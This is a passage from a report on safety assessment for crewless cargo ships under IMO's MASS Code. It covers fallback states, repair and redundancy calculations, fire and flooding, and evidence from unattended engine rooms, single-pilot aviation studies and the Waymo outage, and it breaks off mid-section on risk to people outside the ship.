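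IMO adds that "being in a fallback state should not result in an intolerable risk". If the assessed risk is high enough, a ship in normal operation should always have at least two independent fallback states. On this reading, the freighter's owner could not rely on drifting as a fallback 3 miles from the shoal in a strong wind. Station keeping and automatic anchoring also would not count as two independent states if both drew power from the same switchboard.

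IMO defines an intolerable risk only as one that is neither negligible nor tolerable, so the owner and the flag administration still have to agree on a limit. The chapter on system design also uses "fallback state" for continued operation at reduced performance, which elsewhere in the Code would often be a degraded state inside the envelope. An owner should specify whether each entry in the concept of operations means a fallback state or a degraded state.

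Rules for leaving a fallback state deserve as much attention as rules for entering one. Under European rules, a fully automated car may leave its minimal risk condition only after self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. *Automated vehicles* (2026) finds that the rest of the procedure is largely unspecified, including what to do after a partial failure such as the loss of a backup power supply. A ship could face a similar problem if its link to the control centre returns for a few seconds and then fails again. A working link may also be unsafe to use because an attacker has compromised the control centre. In that case, IMO wants the ship to stay in a fallback state until a secure centre or another location is available to take control.

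### When nobody can repair a machine

Repair is easy to leave out of an inventory of controls because it seldom looks like a safety measure. An engineer aboard can replace a failed pump in a few hours, but without one the pump stays broken until the ship reaches port. Chapter 15 of the Code allows qualified people to monitor faults and correct them remotely, but from shore they can only restart or switch over equipment, not replace a worn part such as a bearing.

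If a machine fails on average once in *M* hours, at a constant rate, the probability that it fails during a voyage of *T* hours is:

1 − e^(−*T*/*M*)

For one failure per 1,000 hours and a 240-hour voyage, this gives 0.21. Two independent machines, both running, will both fail with probability 0.21 × 0.21, or about 0.05. The next table also shows what happens if 10% of each machine's failures have a cause that stops all of them, such as contaminated fuel:

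| Machines aboard (one is enough) | 240 hours, independent | 240 hours, 10% shared causes | 500 hours, independent | 500 hours, 10% shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.046 | 0.061 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.094 |

On the shorter voyage, shared causes raise the figure for two machines by about a third and triple it for three.

The same formula can be used to estimate how much an engineer aboard reduces the risk. If the engineer can always repair a failed machine within 10 hours, the ship loses both of two independent machines only if the second fails before the first is repaired. The probability of this is about 0.005, compared with 0.046 without repair, a roughly ninefold reduction. A crewless ship can recover part of this benefit by heading for port after the first failure. If it can always reach one within 24 hours, the probability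 of losing both machines is about 0.009.

The other option is to buy a more reliable machine. A single machine would have to average about 3,800 hours between failures to match two ordinary ones with 10% shared causes on the 240-hour voyage. Ware and Collette (2024), in *Statistical Reliability Analysis of Marine Systems with varied Levels of Redundancy*, note that designers have little guidance on which approach is best and that highly reliable components may be hard to obtain.

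The 500 hours in the table come from MUNIN, a research project on crewless ships. In *A probabilistic model to evaluate the resilience of unattended machinery plants*, Abaei, Hekkenberg and colleagues (2022) use this figure as the minimum time an engine room must run without human intervention. Their model distinguishes faults that can wait for maintenance from those that stop a machine, and estimates how often each occurs. They applied it to a merchant ship in European short-sea trade, comparing engine rooms with and without spare units for the riskiest components. They expect the failure rate of an unattended engine room to rise over time. If it does, the constant rate in the table is too optimistic for long voyages. They also argue that a low failure probability is not enough, because the plant has to recover from failures nobody predicted.

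Eriksen (2021), in *Autonomous Ships from the Perspective of Operation and Maintenance*, found in case studies that spare machinery can make failures much less likely. But Eriksen regards reliability as a very serious obstacle for uncrewed ships, because failures are hard to predict, some also disable the spare machinery, and repair at sea is unlikely. Large ships also need a lot of routine maintenance, and removing the crew does not reduce this much. Maintenance is a smaller barrier for small ships, which is consistent with the kinds of crewless vessel now in service.

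The *Mayflower* autonomous ship sailed from Plymouth, England, for Plymouth, Massachusetts, but mechanical problems led it to Halifax, Nova Scotia, instead, where it arrived on 5 June 2022, according to *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022). It could divert because it was still able to reach a port. A ship that loses all propulsion in mid-ocean may have plenty of room to drift but be days away from a tug.

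### Fire and flooding without a crew

In the accidents that Wróbel and colleagues replayed, having no crew made the damage worse in most fires and floods. Fixed equipment can replace some of what people do:

| Task | Possible replacement | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and confirm a fire | Smoke and heat detectors, cameras | Investigate an odd smell, or see through thick smoke |
| Put the fire out | Gas flooding, sprinklers, water mist | Open a container and reach the fire inside |
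| Stop it spreading | Remote dampers and doors, fixed cooling sprays | Free a jammed damper, or cool a place with no nozzle |
| Find a leak | Water-level sensors, stability software | Look behind cargo for the source |
| Control flooding | Remote valves and pumps | Plug a hole, or clear a blocked pump inlet |

IMO wants one means of detecting a fire and a separate one for confirming it. On a crewed ship, somebody can go and look. A smoke detector and a camera on the same power supply would not be fully independent. The ship also needs ways to find the seat of the fire, track smoke and temperature in adjacent spaces, and pass this information to firefighters arriving from outside the ship. Operators must be able to control every active fire protection system remotely and from on board.

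Gas fire suppression can work better without a crew. On a crewed ship, the master has to make sure everyone has left the engine room before releasing the gas, and the fire grows in the meantime. On an empty ship, the release can be almost immediate, though the Code still calls for warnings and isolation in case maintenance workers are aboard. However, many ships carry only enough gas for one full discharge into the largest protected space, and an empty ship has no crew to fight the fire with hoses if it reignites.

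Fighting the fire can also put the ship into a fallback state. Extinguishing gas works only in a closed space, so the ship has to shut off the ventilation and normally stop the engines in that space. If it is the only engine room, the freighter starts to drift. When a fire is in a compartment directly linked to the control of the ship, the Code says the ship must either stay under control or enter a fallback state. A fire confined to any other single compartment should cause neither a loss of control nor a fallback state. An assessor should check that the planned fallback state still works without the burning compartment, and that the drift calculation starts when the engines stop.

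For flooding, IMO asks for a stability control system that continuously assesses the ship's stability, identifies flooded spaces and raises alerts. It should also suggest remedies when the ship no longer meets its stability criteria. The chapter adds no requirement for pumps or valves that work without a crew, so a ship could detect a leak but have no means of stopping it.

If a hole of 100 square centimetres opens 3 metres below the waterline, the standard formula for flow through an opening gives an initial inflow of about 166 cubic metres of water an hour. At that rate, a 500-cubic-metre compartment fills in about three hours, or in 7.6 hours if a pump removes 100 cubic metres an hour. The real times are somewhat longer because the flow slows once the water inside rises above the hole. A seafarer who plugged nine tenths of the hole would cut the inflow to about 17 cubic metres an hour,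 well within the pump's capacity. With nobody aboard to do this, the ship needs a larger pump, a design that survives with the compartment full, or a salvage tug that arrives before the compartment fills.

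## Results from aircraft, cars and engine rooms that reduced human control

For more than fifty years, ships have sailed with nobody in the engine room, though with engineers still aboard. More recently, aviation researchers have studied airliners with one pilot at the controls during cruise, and robotaxis have carried passengers with no driver. Large crewless cargo ships cannot yet provide this kind of evidence, and an assessor who uses these cases instead has to check how closely each one resembles a crewless ship.

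### Engine rooms without a continuous watch

An engineer on watch may hear a bearing fail or smell fuel before any instrument reacts. IMO's *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971) defines an engine room as unattended when the watchkeeper can no longer directly use sight, smell, touch and hearing to detect danger. The space still counts as unattended with an engineer in a control room next door, unless that engineer can see the machinery properly and somebody inspects it at reasonable intervals.

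IMO recommended a replacement for each part of the watchkeeper's job:

| What the watchkeeper did | What replaced it |
|---|---|
| Noticed a fire | Detectors that check themselves for faults and switch to emergency power if the main supply fails |
| Noticed a leak | Bilge alarms, and a warning if an automatic pump runs unusually often or cannot keep up |
| Stopped a failing machine | Automatic shutdown after serious faults such as loss of lubricating oil, with an override on the bridge for the main engine |
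| Started a spare machine | A standby generator that starts and connects itself, and automatic changeover for other duplicated machinery essential to propulsion and steering |
| Controlled the engine | Control from the bridge; if this fails, an alarm sounds and the propeller keeps its speed and direction until somebody takes local control |

The alarms sound on the bridge, in the engine control room and in the engineers' accommodation. The officer on the bridge can see whether an engineer has accepted an alarm and is dealing with the fault. An engineer who enters the engine room alone needs a way to signal to an attended station that they are safe.

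These arrangements assume, as IMO stated, that qualified people are available to answer the alarms. IMO also wanted enough crew aboard to return to a continuous watch if an essential alarm or control failed. The flag administration could agree to leave the space unattended only after the owner had shown, during the ship's first period of operation, that the equipment was reliable. Automation therefore took over detection and the first response, but people still did the diagnosis and repair.

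Amendments that took effect on 1 September 1984 added detailed requirements for periodically unattended engine rooms to SOLAS, the main international convention on ship safety (U.S. Coast Guard, 1984). Justice Canada's *Remote Control and Monitoring Systems in Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces* requires the arrangement to be as safe as continuous watchkeeping by engineers. Crews also prepare the space each time they leave it unattended. The checklist in the International Chamber of Shipping's *Engine Room Procedures Guide* includes confirming that the fire detectors are active, the bridge can start the fire pumps, and nobody is still inside.

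Marine Insight's *Real Life Incident* describes how an engineer's presence helped locate a fault on an unnamed ship. The crew left the engine room at 15:00. At 16:53 an alarm in the duty engineer's cabin indicated a problem with a fuel purifier. On the way to the purifier, the engineer smelled burning plastic and traced it to the electrical board that supplied the purifiers and fuel pumps. The alarm had worked but indicated the wrong machine, so a remote operator who received it and could not smell the burning might have restarted the purifier.

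#### Did accidents increase?

Nobody seems to have directly compared accident rates for attended and unattended engine rooms. The nearest evidence is on total crew size, from the US National Academies' *Crew Size and Maritime Safety* (1990). Between 1970 and 1988, the share of the world's ships lost each year fell from about 0.65% to 0.32%. Over roughly the same period, average crews on US ships shrank from the low thirties to the low twenties, and injuries per seafarer on US deep-water ships fell by more than 40%.

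These figures rule out a disastrous effect but do not show that smaller crews were safe, because technology, operating procedures and regulation improved at the same time. The committee could not separate the effect of crew size from these improvements, since none of the casualty databases recorded crew size in a searchable form. More than a quarter of the original US accident reports did not give the number of people aboard.

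One operator with better data reduced the crews of its 16 container ships from 34 to 21 over six years, and the annual number of injuries per crew member stayed stable. That implies about 38% fewer total injuries, because fewer people were aboard. However, these data don't measure the risk of fire or flooding, and the National Academies called them grossly insufficient for general conclusions.

The committee also looked up 51 ships from operators reported to use small crews and found 13 accidents in 448 ship-years, but it had no comparable ships with larger crews. A modest increase in accidents could easily have gone unnoticed, because at that accident rate an assessor would need about 2,700 ship-years from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase at the usual 5% significance level.

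More recent insurance data also do not appear to separate attended from unattended engine rooms. According to Gard's *Engine room fires are still a major concern*, nearly 60% of the fires and explosions in its hull and machinery claims from 2017 to 2024 started in the engine room. Most of the fires on engines and their components began with a failure in a flammable oil system, usually in low-pressure fuel pipes. IMO's 1971 list recommended screens for high-pressure fuel pipes where necessary, so an assessor should not assume that following it deals with today's most common cause.

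#### What carries over to a crewless ship

The list of alarms, shutdowns and automatic changeovers is a good starting point for any crewless engine room. The *Dali*'s crew had bypassed some of this automation, so an assessor should also check how it is used in service. Riviera's *Engineroom alarms need dedicated standards* reports that in January 2026 the Institute of Marine Engineering, Science and Technology was still asking IMO for performance standards specific to engine room alarms.

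The safety record of unattended engine rooms carries over much less well to crewless ships. Somebody passively supervises an unattended engine room and can get there with tools within minutes. Crews also leave it for only hours at a time, whereas the MUNIN project wanted a crewless engine room to run for 500 hours. If the alarm system on a crewless freighter fails, nobody is aboard to resume watches, so the owner needs another response, such as diverting the ship to port.

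### One pilot in the cruise

Large airliners need two pilots, and on long flights airlines add more so the pilots can take turns resting. Manufacturers proposed letting one pilot of a two-pilot crew sleep during the cruise while the other flew alone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this arrangement, which it calls *extended minimum-crew operations*, could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

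The main control removed is the attention of the second pilot, who checks the first pilot's decisions, shares the work and notices if the first pilot falls ill. To replace this, the manufacturers proposed more automation, including systems to monitor the pilot's condition and hold the aircraft steady if the pilot collapses. They did not give the researchers details of several of these systems, so the researchers could not estimate how well they would work.

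#### How the study worked

In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Zon and Roelen (2025) started from a description of how two pilots handle a set of scenarios, grouped into coordinating the flight, controlling the aircraft's movement, managing its path and dealing with contingencies. They then reconsidered each scenario with one pilot resting, asking what was lost and whether anything replaced it. Their evidence came from published research, interviews with industry, a survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments. They did not produce accident probabilities.

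Five problems remained:

| Problem | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Incapacitation | In an older simulation, a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle incapacitation. No single instrument can detect every form of it. |
| Fatigue | In one experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period. |
| Sleep inertia (impaired thinking after waking) | It can last up to 35 minutes, and pilots judge their own recovery poorly. |
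| Cross-checking | Software can check some predictable tasks, but no known solution covers them all. |
| Physiological needs | Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks. The single-pilot period could last two and a half hours. |

Some of these problems combine. If the lone pilot urgently needs the toilet, the only pilot left at the controls has just woken up. A sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet leaves about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, in which the sleeping pilot must wake, understand what has happened and put on a mask.

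The researchers considered having cabin crew check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If a pilot is equally likely to collapse at any moment, the next check would come an average of 7.5 minutes after the collapse, five times as long as a fellow pilot took to notice. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew to make these checks.

#### What happened in the simulators

Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in two scenarios, one with a passenger whose illness got worse and one with the loss of both hydraulic systems. The captain left the cockpit and the other pilot flew alone until something went wrong. To allow for sleep inertia, the captain was supposed to take no part in decisions for 15 minutes after being called back.

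In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot diverted to another airport without waiting for the captain. In four of those, the crew chose a different airport once the captain was back on duty. One pilot who did wait, despite a double hydraulic failure, kept flying towards Iceland until the captain could take part, leaving nearer airports behind. Another pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot while dealing with the first failure and noticed only because a second warning sounded.

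Most captains also started helping before the 15 minutes were up. This did no harm in the simulator because they had been waiting in a briefing room or coffee bar and had not slept. But it suggests that crews will soon stop following a procedure that requires an experienced person to watch an emergency without helping.

A smaller experiment tested how pilots perform soon after waking. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, planned to test ten crews twice each but recruited only five and tested each once. Three crews had an engine fire about three minutes after the pilot flying alone had to call the resting pilot. They completed the main actions as quickly as the other two crews, whose pilots had been working together again for 40 minutes. However, one of the three woken pilots felt unfit to act, and the other pilot had to do everything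 alone.

#### The conclusion and what it means for ships

Zon and Roelen concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA accepted this for current cockpit designs. It now wants manufacturers to develop new cockpit technology and prove its benefit with two pilots aboard before anyone considers removing one. Goytia (2025) reports in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that the agency had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030.

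The study did not show that the two arrangements were equally safe, and with nine crews in one experiment and five in the other, it could not have done so even if they were. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots, whose members have jobs as well as lives at stake, goes further, arguing that automation can add safety for two pilots but cannot make up for the absence of one. The study could not test this claim because the proposed replacements were not available.

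Sleep inertia is probably the most useful of these results for ships, because several plans for small crews rely on waking an off-duty person. The captains Wróbel and colleagues surveyed expected to take over within minutes of a call, but a captain who has just woken may think poorly for half an hour. An assessor should therefore give a sleeping backup a higher failure probability than one who is awake.

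Another shared problem is detecting that the only supervisor has stopped responding, and ships already have an alarm for it. The Dutch government lists the bridge navigational watch alarm system among standard ship alarms. It sounds elsewhere on the ship if the officer does not respond to it. IMO's performance standard lets the owner set the interval between checks at 3 to 12 minutes. At 12 knots the freighter covers 2.4 nautical miles in 12 minutes, so a remote operator watching it in a busy channel would need a much shorter interval.

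Aircraft are an imperfect comparison for ships. An aircraft cannot stop, and some of its emergencies allow only seconds to respond, so a ship may manage with a slower backup. But a lone pilot gets clear warnings of most technical failures and help from air traffic control, while a ship's officer or operator may have to notice an unlit boat without help.

### Cars without a driver

Car engineers had to put a value on the driver long before anyone removed one. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles from the International Organization for Standardization, has them rate each hazard that a malfunction could cause. They rate its severity, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and its *controllability*, which is the chance that the driver or other people involved can avoid the harm. The three ratings together give an automotive safety integrity level from A to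 D, with D the most demanding. (These are separate from the SIL 1 to 4 of IEC 61508.)

With the highest severity and exposure, controllability alone decides the level:

| Who can usually avoid the harm | Controllability class | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| At least 99% of drivers | C1 | B |
| 90% to 99% of drivers | C2 | C |
| Fewer than 90%, or nobody | C3 | D |

A function that automatically slows a car behind traffic needs level B if almost any driver would brake when it fails. It needs level D if the car has no driver and nobody else can prevent the crash. The fault is no more severe or frequent, but the system must now prevent the crashes that the driver would have prevented. The standard's target rate for dangerous random hardware failures therefore falls tenfold, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ per hour.

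The developer can sometimes split a level D requirement between two level B systems if they are sufficiently independent. A ship's two fallback states must also be sufficiently independent.

An assessor could usefully add a controllability column to a ship's inventory of controls, for the share of qualified officers who would prevent the harm in the time available. A C1 rating implies a failure probability of at most 0.01, which HSE regards as the best achievable for an operator answering an alarm. Demonstrating this for one scenario with 95% confidence would take 299 trials without a failure. Shipowners would struggle to find 299 navigators for such trials, whereas car makers can find that many ordinary drivers fairly easily.

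ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions. If a camera system works as designed but fails to recognise a cyclist, that failure comes under a different standard, ISO 21448. The freighter's tracking software could therefore meet the highest level under ISO 26262 and still steer the ship into the fishing boat.

#### Remote assistance and the San Francisco power cut

A Waymo robotaxi can request advice from a person in a control centre when its software cannot resolve a situation alone. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that these assistants advise the car but do not take control of it. The car waits for an answer, so the arrangement works only while people can answer quickly.

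On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in streets that were already jammed. Waymo eventually suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over and park.

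*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials later counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the count of stoppages is probably more reliable, since one car can stop several times. People had to move vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

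The help line for emergency services also became overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one caller waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. If all 70 had been on duty, each would have had to handle about 23 of the long stoppages. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give the ratio of operators to cars.

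Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right for the backlog. But Axios reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, and the public accounts do not show how many cars were waiting for a person and how many had lost their connection.

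#### What an owner of several ships can learn from it

This outage was a city-scale example of the shared-fault case in the operator workload model. One event caused the requests, slowed the answers and filled the streets where the cars were waiting. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and says they worked in smaller outages. The precaution became a hazard as the fleet grew, even though no individual car became less capable. An owner who adds ships to a remote operations centre should therefore reassess the ships already assigned to it.

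Waymo's ordinary operating experience would not have revealed the problem, because its cars had mostly needed help one at a time. They had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver, equivalent to one freighter steaming non-stop at 12 knots for about 830 years. No crewless cargo fleet has come close to that distance. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a failure in a blackout, regulators should demand proof that the fleet could handle an earthquake. For ships, the equivalent might be the loss of satellite positioning across a whole strait.

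A car in city traffic can stop in a few seconds and stay where it is, but a ship needs far more room and drifts once it has stopped. IMO's manoeuvring standards normally allow a ship 15 times its own length to stop with its engine full astern, which is 1.8 kilometres for a 120-metre freighter. But ships are usually much further apart than cars at a junction, so a control centre may have several minutes to decide which ship to help first.

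When vehicles block one another, the order in which remote staff help them matters. Some robotaxis were blocking others, and Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that such a jam is hard to clear if remote assistance treats each vehicle separately. Similarly, a control centre with three ships waiting outside one port needs one plan that covers all of them.

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce how often its cars request help. Wang reports that the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars don't need to request help at traffic lights that are out. A shipowner could similarly send every ship one instruction when a port loses power. This removes the queue of requests, but also the separate human check on each vehicle, and a mistaken instruction would reach every ship at once. The assessor should list the instruction as a possible common cause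 failure and ask who checks it before it goes out.

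## Getting the residual risk accepted by the authorities

An assessor can calculate a ship's residual risk, but someone with legal authority, mainly the flag administration, has to accept it. A classification society often checks the technical details. The administration can use different tests, and the same ship can pass one and fail another. It can compare the ship with a conventional one. It can set limits and make the owner reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Or it can require a qualified person to be in a particular place.

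### Three tests for one freighter

#### Equivalence to a conventional ship

IMO bases the MASS Code on equivalence, meaning that an autonomous ship should reach the level of safety, security and environmental protection "expected of a conventional ship". In the freighter example, collisions rose from 0.01 a year with an officer on the bridge to 0.04 with a remote operator, so the remotely supervised ship fails this test. Nobody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, because society already accepts the risk of conventional ships, but the administration does need to know how safe those ships are.

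#### Fixed limits and reasonable practicability

Under the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a risk above an upper limit is intolerable and a risk below a lower limit needs no further reduction. In between, the owner must adopt every measure whose cost is reasonable for the risk it removes. IMO's figures are in its guidelines for Formal Safety Assessment (FSA), a method for developing IMO rules. The 2018 edition has these limits for one person's yearly risk of death:

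| Person | Upper limit, existing ships | Upper limit, new ships | Negligible below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew member | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Passenger | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| Member of the public ashore | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |

It is unclear whether a fisherman in another boat counts as crew or as a member of the public. If the freighter's 0.04 collisions a year kill half a person each on average, and the victims come from 100 fishermen who work along the route, each fisherman's added risk of death is 1 in 5,000 a year. Under the limits for existing ships, that risk is tolerable for crew but intolerable for the public.

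For risks between the limits, the guidelines use the gross cost of averting a fatality (GCAF), which is the cost of a measure divided by the number of deaths it prevents. Suppose separate cameras for the remote operator cost $500,000 over 20 years and reduce collisions from 0.048 to 0.040 a year. Over that time they prevent 0.16 collisions and 0.08 deaths, so the GCAF is $6.25 million. The guidelines' threshold was $3 million, which would make the cameras too expensive. Germany and the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) proposed $8.7 million in *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024), based on 2019 data, which would make the cameras worth buying. IMO has since approved a new revision of the guidelines, according to IACS's *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026), and an assessor should take the threshold from that revision.

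A second measure, the net cost, subtracts economic benefits before dividing. Germany and IACS wanted analysts to look at the gross cost first, because people can make a favoured option look better by adding benefits to it. For example, if the owner of an autonomous ship presents remote operation and the new cameras as one package, the saved wages could make its net cost negative, and almost any package would pass.

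An owner could also use the cost test to argue for removing the officers, even though the ship would then fail the equivalence test. Replacing the officer with the remote operator adds 0.03 collisions, or 0.015 deaths, a year. At $8.7 million per death, those deaths are valued at about $130,000 a year, probably less than the cost of keeping officers on watch around the clock. But the calculation leaves out injuries, damage and pollution, and ALARP is meant for deciding which measures to add. An administration that follows the Code should reject the argument, because equivalence is the Code's basic principle.

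#### A person in a required place

STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, requires the officer in charge of a navigational watch to be physically present on the bridge or in a directly associated location. A surveyor can easily check compliance. The rule also preserves safety controls that nobody wrote down, because the officer is there to respond to whatever happens. However, it requires only presence, so it is met even if the officer is asleep.

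IMO lets an administration treat a remote operations centre as a location directly associated with the bridge, so an officer hundreds of kilometres away could meet a rule written for someone in a room next to the bridge. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), one delegation objected that there was too little experience with these centres to decide this, but the working group kept the provision. Because the Code is voluntary, another country could still read the convention more strictly.

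### Scope and approval steps

The Code applies to cargo ships covered by the general provisions of SOLAS, which broadly means ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. It excludes passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft, warships and government ships in non-commercial service. A ship comes under the Code only if its technology supports or replaces something the crew aboard would otherwise do, and the administration finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient for it. One autonomous function is enough, even if people aboard do everything else.

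IMO divides approval into five steps:

| Step | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Preliminary design development | Concept of operations, high-level risk assessment, first version of the approval basis |
| Preliminary design approval | Full risk assessment, summary of who or what performs each task, list of deviations from existing rules, test plan |
| Testing and simulation | Test reports linked to the plan and the design |
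| Final approval | Summary of why the ship is equivalent, final design, operating restrictions |
| Operation | Updated documents if the approved concept or its assumptions change |

The approval basis contains the requirements that the ship must meet. The owner and the administration agree on the evaluation criteria, but IMO expects the approval basis to change considerably during the process, and the steps may overlap. This is sensible for a new technology, but it also makes it possible to relax a requirement after the ship has failed to meet it. A reviewer should keep every version and ask for the reason behind any change that followed a disappointing test.

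Simulation may support full-scale testing but should not replace it. The practical exception is testing dangerous encounters with other ships, where simulation has to take over because nobody can safely stage hundreds of them at sea. The full-scale trial can instead check that the simulator reproduces the real ship's response times and manoeuvres.

### How many independent layers are enough?

Chapter 7 does not prescribe a risk assessment method, but the assessment should cover random, systematic and systemic failures, and the owner should eliminate hazards through design where possible. IMO also wants the test plan to verify that the mitigation measures credited in the assessment work. If an assessment assumes a failure probability of 0.2 for the remote operator, the plan therefore needs to include trials that can support that figure.

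Under section 7.9, mitigation should consist mainly of independent layers, including fallback states, and the number of layers should be "proportional to the risk". IMO does not specify a number, and strict proportionality would make little sense. If each layer fails one time in ten, a scenario that is ten times as frequent needs one more layer, not ten times as many.

According to the section, assessors should also consider events that affect several systems at once. Suppose one cause defeats every safety layer in 1% of cases, and each layer otherwise fails independently 10% of the time. Two layers then fail together in 2.0% of cases, three in 1.1% and four in 1.0%. The fourth layer adds almost no protection, so an owner who offers a long list of layers should also have to estimate how often they fail together.

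RBAT is one way to fill the gap, since its matrices specify how many external measures each severity level needs. An administration that prefers another method should agree on a similar scale before the owner counts the measures.

### The people the Code still requires

IMO requires a human master for every ship in every mode of operation. The master may be ashore, and several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time. A master needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

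Under the Code, the master should be aboard if there are "crew or persons on board". This rule protects the people on the ship, but it also prevents an owner from putting the master ashore while keeping two engineers aboard for repairs. The owner could comply by removing the engineers too, but the ship would then lose the repair and firefighting they provide. Read literally, the rule also applies when a crewless ship rescues somebody from the water. IMO probably did not intend this, because elsewhere it expects survivors on such a ship to talk to the remote operations centre.

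The ship needs a safe manning document stating the minimum number of qualified people, and the centre needs one for each ship it operates. These documents should allow for fatigue, fallback states and emergencies as well as normal operation. Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to STCW standards, and the administration may decide that certain tasks have to stay aboard.

A centre with several ships also needs a master plan for watchkeeping, approved by every administration concerned. For six ships under six flags, that means six authorities. Each will look first at its own ship, so the plan should show what happens when all six need help at the same time, as in the storm and software-fault examples.

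The navigation system also needs an override that is simple, takes effect immediately and is independent of the system it controls. A stop button in the remote operations centre is not independent if its signal passes through the navigation computer, because the button will not work when that computer freezes. The assessor should trace the signal from the button to the rudder and engine, then test the button with the navigation system disabled.

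### How far can an owner withdraw supervision?

IMO defines an autonomous process as one that can determine control actions "without human intervention" under specified conditions. Yet under section 8.7, the responsible crew and remote operators "should always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions, without risk to the outcome. The two provisions are compatible if a person stands by without intervening, but they conflict when an owner automates a function so that nobody has to.

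Nobody could follow section 8.7 exactly as written. An operator ashore cannot take over while the link is down, and IMO itself provides fallback states for that case. Every takeover also carries some risk, as the ferry experiment showed.

On a more workable reading, the owner must organise the staff and equipment so that somebody can take over whenever the link works. Fallback states cover the times when the link is down, and the risk of a failed takeover counts towards the residual risk. The Code requires a master with the means to intervene, so at least one person always has the duty, and an owner can't avoid it by reading it as applying only to people made responsible for a function and then making nobody responsible.

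Within these limits, an owner can probably end continuous watching. IMO asks people to supervise the system and verify its decisions only "as appropriate", so it leaves room for passive supervision. The operator still needs "ample time and sufficient information". In the earlier time budget, the freighter's passive supervisor was slightly too late, and would get no alert about a fishing boat that the software had discarded. Before withdrawing the active supervisor, the owner would need to add a separate detector for such boats and give the passive supervisor more time, perhaps by lowering the ship's speed or extending its detection range.

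Sharing an operator among ships is harder to justify. When an emergency alarm sounds, IMO wants "dedicated human operators, including the master" to be able to take control until the emergency is over. An operator responsible for six ships can meet this if only one has an emergency and somebody else takes over the other five. If a software fault stops all six, it is hard to see how the operator could be dedicated to any of them.

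The administration can agree to waive chapters in the third part of the Code, which includes the override, but the human oversight provisions are in the second part, whose principles apply in all cases. Because the Code is voluntary, an administration could still approve an unsupervised ship under its national law, but it should not describe the ship as complying with the Code.

### Which conventional ship is the baseline?

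IMO does not specify which conventional ship an autonomous ship should be compared with. It could be the average ship in the world fleet, a new and well-run ship on the same route, or one that barely meets the rules. The choice can determine the result, since a remote operator may perform as well as a tired officer but worse than an alert one.

Accident records are more useful for assessing a whole ship than a single function. The total accident rate of crewed ships already reflects everything their crews prevent, apart from accidents that nobody reported. But the records don't show how much each person contributes to preventing accidents, which an assessor needs to know to predict what will happen when that person leaves. The assessor may therefore have a fairly good baseline for the crewed ship but only a rough guess, for the most part, at the risk of its crewless successor.

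Germany and IACS proposed that risk models should typically give a higher risk than the historical data, to allow for unreported accidents. This is cautious when the result has to stay below a fixed limit. In an equivalence test, however, raising only the conventional ship's estimated risk makes it easier for the new ship to pass, so the assessor should apply the same correction to both ships.

Supporters of the equivalence test have two reasonable replies. An owner can run officers and remote operators through the same scenarios, so that many errors in the simulator or the traffic model affect both results equally. The owner can also keep the conventional requirements wherever possible and justify only the deviations, which the approval process already requires the owner to list. The first reply is stronger, because a list of deviations covers only what the rules require. It would not have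 included the *Dali*'s electrician, whose presence in the engine room was the chief engineer's decision.

Neither reply helps much with rare accidents, such as a fire that needs 24 hours of firefighting. Adding a fixed upper limit on risk is useful for these accidents because it prevents an owner from using a poor baseline to justify an intolerable risk. The limit should apply to people outside the ship as well as those aboard.

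### When risk moves from the crew to other people

Removing the crew protects them completely from accidents at sea, but it may increase the danger to others. These illustrative figures show deaths per year from one freighter:

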